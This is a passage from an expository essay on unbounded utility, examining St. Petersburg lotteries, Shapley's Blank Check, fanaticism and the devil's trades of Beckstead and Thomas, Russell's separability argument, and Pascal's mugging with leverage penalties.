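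An infinitely good life isn't equal in value to a St. Petersburg ticket, either. If utility equals dollars, the ticket is better than any finite sum of money. But the infinitely good life is better than every prize the ticket could pay, so it is also better than the ticket. Russell and Isaacs show that no outcome is exactly as good as the ticket. Any outcome is either no better than some finite sum, and so worse than the ticket, or better than every finite sum, and so better than the ticket.

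### Lotteries without chance

Shapley argued in a sequel that the St. Petersburg paradox and the problem of unbounded utility have little to do with each other. *Lotteries and menus* (1977), the journal version of the sequel, cites Aumann's reply.

The first half of the argument is that bounding utility leaves the paradox in place. According to the abstract of Shapley's *Lotteries and Menus* (1976), one can modify the lottery so that utilities are bounded and utility proportional to money still looks as absurd as before. Suppose an agent's utility equals dollars up to 2^1,000,000 dollars and stays constant above that. This function is bounded, so it satisfies Arrow's theorem, yet the agent values a ticket at $1,000,001. Someone who pays that price recovers it only if the first 19 tosses all land tails, about once in 524,000 games.

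The same is true of Aumann's gamble. If the best possible outcome has 10^30 times the utility of a long and happy life, an agent with bounded utility would still accept almost certain death for a one in 10^29 chance at that outcome. Any bound satisfies Arrow's theorem, but someone who shares Aumann's intuition needs a fairly low one. How low depends on the chances at which they would refuse the gamble, which no axiom determines.

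The second half of the argument is that unbounded utility causes logical trouble even in choices that involve no chance. Shapley's example is a game called "Blank Check", in which a person chooses from a menu of outcomes ranked only from worse to better. In the simplest version, the player receives a signed check and may write in any finite sum. Whatever the sum, a dollar more would have been better, so there is no best choice, and an agent who always picks the best available option can't choose at all.

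The trouble in Blank Check comes from a menu without a best item, and it isn't obvious that this is a problem about unbounded utility. An agent with the bounded utility function w/(w + 1) also prefers every larger sum to every smaller one, and so has no best amount to write. The utility functions w and w/(w + 1) rank sums of money identically, and Blank Check depends only on that ranking. If the account behind the check holds a finite sum, the trouble disappears, much as it does when the St. Petersburg bank has a limit.

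Bounded utility does help once we ask how much the player loses by stopping. If utility is w/(w + 1), a player who writes $999,999 has a utility of 0.999999 and could have gained less than a millionth of a unit by writing more, which they might reasonably call close enough. If utility equals dollars, no sum is close enough, because the possible gain from writing more is always unlimited. But this comparison depends on the size of differences in utility, which we usually measure through choices among lotteries, so it brings lotteries back into the problem.

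Russell and Isaacs discuss a reply to puzzles of this kind, which they credit to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. If every option on an infinite menu is worse than some other option, choosing a worse option doesn't seem especially blameworthy. On this view, the problem in Blank Check is the menu, and there may be nothing wrong with the player's preferences. If the St. Petersburg lottery raised only the same difficulty, it would be a weak argument for bounded utility.

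However, the lottery also causes trouble when the agent has only a few options, including one that no other option is sure to beat. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Lin values money in proportion to its amount and holds a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers her $100 and a ticket to a second St. Petersburg game, played with another coin, in exchange for her ticket. The trip costs $50, so the exchange looks good, and she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has already been played and that the stranger's ticket pays $16. She doesn't know the result of her own game, so her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

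Lin would have done the same whatever the second ticket paid, because every prize is finite. She could have foreseen this from the start, and she would certainly have been better off staying at home. But foresight doesn't always prevent a loss. In a variation, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what her own ticket pays and offer to swap tickets if she adds $100. Lin knows that she would accept, since any known prize is worth less to her than an unplayed ticket. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the visit, although she could have let the stranger come, refused the swap and kept the money.

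Lin violates an infinite version of Savage's "sure thing" principle. Under this principle, an agent who would prefer A to B whatever the answer to some question should also prefer A before learning the answer. Savage's version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, but Lin's case involves infinitely many, because a coin may first land heads on any toss. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for the finite principle support the infinite one equally well, since violating either leads people to make choices that are sure to leave them worse off.

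This is a better argument against ranking such tickets than Aumann's intuition, because it doesn't depend on imagining an enormous prize. But it doesn't show that utility must be bounded. An agent with unbounded utility who ranks only lotteries with finite expected utility satisfies the infinite principle within that domain. The agent avoids Lin's losses by not ranking her tickets.

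## What the exchange implies for fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

St. Petersburg lotteries and Aumann's gamble are separate problems for an agent with unbounded utility. Ranking only lotteries with finite expected utility removes the first but not the second, in which a tiny chance of a vast prize outweighs everything else. Bounding utility removes both problems but has drawbacks.

Philosophers call the preference behind the second problem fanaticism. For any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is great enough that a fanatic prefers that chance of it to the sure good. As in Aumann's argument, such a prize always exists if utility has no upper bound. An agent with square-root utility is therefore still a fanatic, even if the agent ranks only lotteries with finite means, as the finite-mean result allows.

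The link between this debate and the notes of 1974 and 1977 is mostly logical, with little direct citation. Russell and Isaacs cite Aumann's note but not Ryan, Arrow or Shapley. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites Arrow's 1971 book of essays for the proposal to bound utility, but none of the four authors' notes.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10^21, so its holder will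 almost certainly die that night.

There are three possible responses. On a "reckless" theory, the whole series of trades is worth making, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a "timid" theory, some trade is not worth making however many years the devil adds. The third response is to deny that betterness is transitive, so each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside.

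Bounded utility makes an agent timid. Suppose the utility of x more years is x/(x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. The agent accepts the first six trades and then holds a ticket for a million years, which have a utility of about 0.999001 if the ticket works. The seventh trade multiplies the chance that it works by 0.999. Since no lifespan has a utility of 1, this is like exchanging 0.999001 for less than 0.999, and the agent refuses even if the devil offers 10^50,000 years at once. Replacing the 1,000 with a trillion only postpones the refusal. For any small cut in probability, some payoff is so close to the bound that no larger payoff can make up for the cut.

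Refusing to risk a million years of life for more of the same seems to me to describe fairly well what many people want, but a bound on utility has stranger consequences. Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee's complaint that, with a bound, you would give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness started late enough. (The argument assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever happens later.) Timidity is also harder to defend when the payoffs are other people's lives, because the millionth life saved doesn't seem to matter less than the first.

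### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's arguments concern moral value of this kind. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative physics research that has a minute chance of producing infinitely many blissful lives. The case for fanaticism also applies if the number of lives is finite but large enough. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems absurd, but he distrusts such reactions to small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance.

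Wilkinson also replies to Bradley Monton, who objects that people live only once and can't expect their long shots to pay off. He says that many people make moral decisions, so if they all maximize expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed. This works if the gambles are independent: a billion people who each take a one-in-a-billion chance have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But if every donation in his own example depends on the same unlikely fact about the structure of the universe, more donors don't make success much more likely.

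His better argument is that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend on events those choices can't affect. Suppose an agent's utility is n/(n + 1,000,000), where n is the number of good lives ever lived. The agent can save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion. If nobody else has ever lived, saving the 1,000 adds about ten times as much expected utility as the gamble. If ten million good lives were lived in ancient Egypt, the gamble adds more, so the agent needs to know about ancient Egypt to decide whom to save.

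An opponent of fanaticism could insist that a known quantity of past value never affects the ranking. Wilkinson shows that this view still faces a problem when the past is uncertain. Suppose someone would rather save one life than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Suppose they also think there is an even chance that the total value of the ancient Indus Valley civilization differs from their middle estimate by more than a billion lives. With a suitable distribution and a large enough prize, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to exceed any given level of total value, and more likely to exceed some levels. Stochastic dominance then implies that the gamble is better. Yet the person knows that if they studied the Indus Valley and learned the truth, whatever it was, they would no longer think so.

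Wilkinson's example uses a Cauchy distribution, which has no expected value. A wide enough distribution with exponential tails and a finite mean would also work, so the domain restriction doesn't block the argument. Bounded expected utility avoids this second difficulty, but only because it allows known past events to affect the ranking, which is the first difficulty.

How much this counts against Arrow depends on what utility measures. Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth dollar or apple can be worth less than the first, and a person's willingness to gamble with money understandably depends on how much they already have. An agent whose utility is the total number of good lives in history would find it much harder to explain why the lives of ancient Egyptians should affect which gambles it takes.

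### Russell's objection

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) presents and then reverses a related argument from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose one option creates a million happy lives with probability 0.999, and another creates 1,000 happy lives in the remaining cases. The first is clearly better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy lives in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 99.9 percent chance of 1,001,000 lives, and the second gives 1,000 lives for certain. If the distant galaxy shouldn't affect the ranking, the first option is still better, which justifies one of the devil's trades. Repeating the argument leads to fanaticism.

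The principle at work, which Russell calls "Separability", is that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. He shows that it conflicts with stochastic dominance once St. Petersburg lotteries are allowed. Let lottery W create 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Lotteries X and Y also depend on a separate bonus coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Y reverses these outcomes. The table gives the number of lives for the first three values of n.

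| Lottery | Heads, n = 1 | Heads, n = 2 | Heads, n = 3 | Tails, n = 1 | Tails, n = 2 | Tails, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a one-half chance of 1 life, a one-quarter chance of 3, a one-eighth chance of 7, and so on. W gives one more life at each of these probabilities, so it is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. By Separability, two copies of W (one here and one in a distant galaxy) must be better than X here and Y there. But the last row of the table is twice the first, so the two combinations produce the same number of lives however the coins land.

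Russell adapts this proof from work by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who draw a different lesson from it. An earlier version of that work, *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, keeps unbounded quantities and gives up the idea that two gambles with the same chances of the same prizes are equally good. If one life is taken away from every outcome of W, the resulting gamble has the same chances of the same prizes as X and as Y. Yet X and Y together always exceed two copies of that gamble by two lives. If the value of a sum is the sum of the values, the agent can't be indifferent among all three. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane call this "a price for unbounded utilities". It is a serious drawback, because the agent must care about *which* coin produces a prize even when the probabilities are the same.

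The contradiction disappears if the agent ranks only lotteries with finite expected value, since expected values then add normally. This restriction helps Ryan with infinite lotteries, but it doesn't affect Beckstead and Thomas's argument, which needs only lotteries with finitely many outcomes and is one of the best arguments for the preference that Aumann found unreasonable. Russell accepts that restricted versions of the principles, with stronger supporting assumptions, still favor fanaticism, though he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

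Bounded utility doesn't fully satisfy the opposite intuition either, because the agent who refused the devil's seventh trade would still give up one certain extra day of life for a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million years. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that no view can reject all such gambles without violating a weak dominance principle, allowing circular preferences, or denying that every outcome could be better or worse.

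### Pascal's mugging

A fanatic is also easy to exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 with a stranger who threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger without a weapon offers Pascal a reward for his wallet instead. (The threat needs utility without a floor, and the reward needs utility without a ceiling.)

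In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with definite numbers. Pascal values each extra day of happy life at one unit of utility, and his wallet is also worth one unit. The mugger promises him 10^18 days, and Pascal gives a probability of 10^−16 that the mugger is honest. The offer has an expected utility of 100, so Pascal pays. If he had been more skeptical, the mugger would have promised more. The story involves no infinite lottery, so the domain restriction doesn't help. Bounding utility does help. If no reward is worth more than a million wallets, Pascal refuses every mugger whom he believes with a probability below one in a million.

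Shapley would presumably tell Pascal to trust the mugger less. This helps only if Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promised utility rises. He refuses every offer if his credence multiplied by the promised utility never exceeds one, the value of the wallet. The table gives the expected utility of three promises under different rules for how his credence depends on u, the number of days promised.

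| Credence in the promise | 10^10 days | 10^20 days | 10^30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16, whatever the promise | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 10^14 |
| 10^−10/√u | 0.00001 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1/(100u) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under the second rule, Pascal becomes more skeptical as the promise grows, but he still pays, even though he assigns the largest promise a probability of only 10^−25. Only the third rule stops him from paying.

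With money, Shapley has a good reason for a rule even stronger than the third, because a bank can't pay out more than it has. It is less clear why credence in a magician's promise should fall so fast as the number he promises grows, since he can say 10^30 as easily as 10^10. Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to how much you could affect if it were true. The rationale is that if vast numbers of people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others. According to the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might apply to such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take into account.

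The penalty also gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose Pascal follows the third rule and the mugger then makes an apple float, which Pascal considers a million times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Pascal's credence in a promise of 10^18 days rises from 10^−20 to 10^−14. He is still almost certain that the floating apple is a trick, but the expected utility of paying has risen from 0.01 to 10,000.

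The third rule is just strict enough to handle each mugger separately, but it can still leave Pascal's total expected utility infinite, as in the St. Petersburg problem. Suppose he assigns a probability of 1/(100 × 10^k) to receiving 10^k days, for every k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possibility adds 0.01 to his expected utility, so the total is infinite. To avoid this, his credence must fall somewhat faster than the prizes grow, for instance by an extra factor of k².

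In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend suggests a different defense, which is to plan for errors in judging small probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and the rest have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger promises enough days that Pascal estimates the offer's expected utility at 1.5. When he guesses the higher chance, the offer is worth about 0.75, and he should plan to refuse. When he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to promise so much more that the offer is worth about 7,500. He should therefore pay the muggers who seem least trustworthy. Correcting for errors can matter in practice, as when a charity estimates the chance that a speculative project will succeed, but any finite correction leaves some offers large enough to accept.

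### Can an agent leave infinite lotteries unranked?

Excluding infinite lotteries doesn't solve Pascal's problem, but it might be enough to make unbounded utility consistent. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves contradictions for agents who rank every probability distribution over outcomes. A short proof of this kind requires no infinite sums. Suppose a lottery gives 3 days of life with probability 1/2, 9 days with probability 1/4, 27 days with probability 1/8, and so on. An agent who values days equally prefers a half chance of 9 days to a sure 3, a half chance of 27 to a sure 9, and so on. Replacing every prize with the better gamble should therefore make the lottery better. But the new lottery gives nothing with probability 1/2, 9 days with probability 1/4, 27 days with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the old lottery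 without its 3-day prize, so it should also be worse.

The argument fails with finitely many prizes, because replacing the last prize introduces a larger one that the old lottery didn't contain. Christiano agrees that one can plausibly reject the premise that the agent ranks every distribution, and says that someone with unbounded utility should reject it.

Russell and Isaacs consider preferences that are complete and transitive over all lotteries with countably many outcomes. They show that such preferences satisfy the infinite version of independence if and only if they satisfy the ordinary version and there is no endless sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some fixed baseline. Ruling out such sequences is a little weaker than requiring bounded utility, because it permits Maggie's infinitely good trip to the aquarium. But it excludes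 the preferences of a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance above zero of extending his life, provided the extension is long enough. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences perfectly reasonable and say that they aren't sure what to conclude.

Richard Kennaway defends the domain restriction in *Utility need not be bounded*, another LessWrong post. He revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility, and compares expected utility with integration. Some functions have no integral, but nobody concludes that the real numbers must be bounded. His axioms admit the St. Petersburg game as a "second-class" option with infinite utility, and exclude worse cases, such as the same game with every other prize turned into a loss.

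A commenter asks what Kennaway would do if someone claiming to be God offered him one of these excluded games for $1,000. If he gives the claim any credence, sending the money is a lottery that his theory can't rank. Kennaway answers that he gives it basically no credence, and that anyone can raise a "yes, but what if?" against any theory. The commenter compares this to escaping Arrow's theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kennaway's axioms exclude less than Savage's do, but the objection seems right for an agent whose credence isn't exactly zero.

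An agent with unbounded utility can still make some choices. Suppose you believe there is a one-in-10^30 chance that you will face a St. Petersburg lottery whether you order tea or coffee. Both orders then have infinite expected utility, but the chance is the same either way, so the independence axiom lets you ignore it and choose the drink you prefer. You can't do this if ordering tea makes the lottery slightly more likely. If you leave infinite lotteries unranked, you must then leave tea and coffee unranked too. If you rank them by ever longer truncated versions of the game, the extra chance outweighs any finite difference between the drinks. If utility lies between 0 and 1, an extra one-in-10^30 chance of the lottery can add at most 10^−30 to the expected utility of ordering tea.
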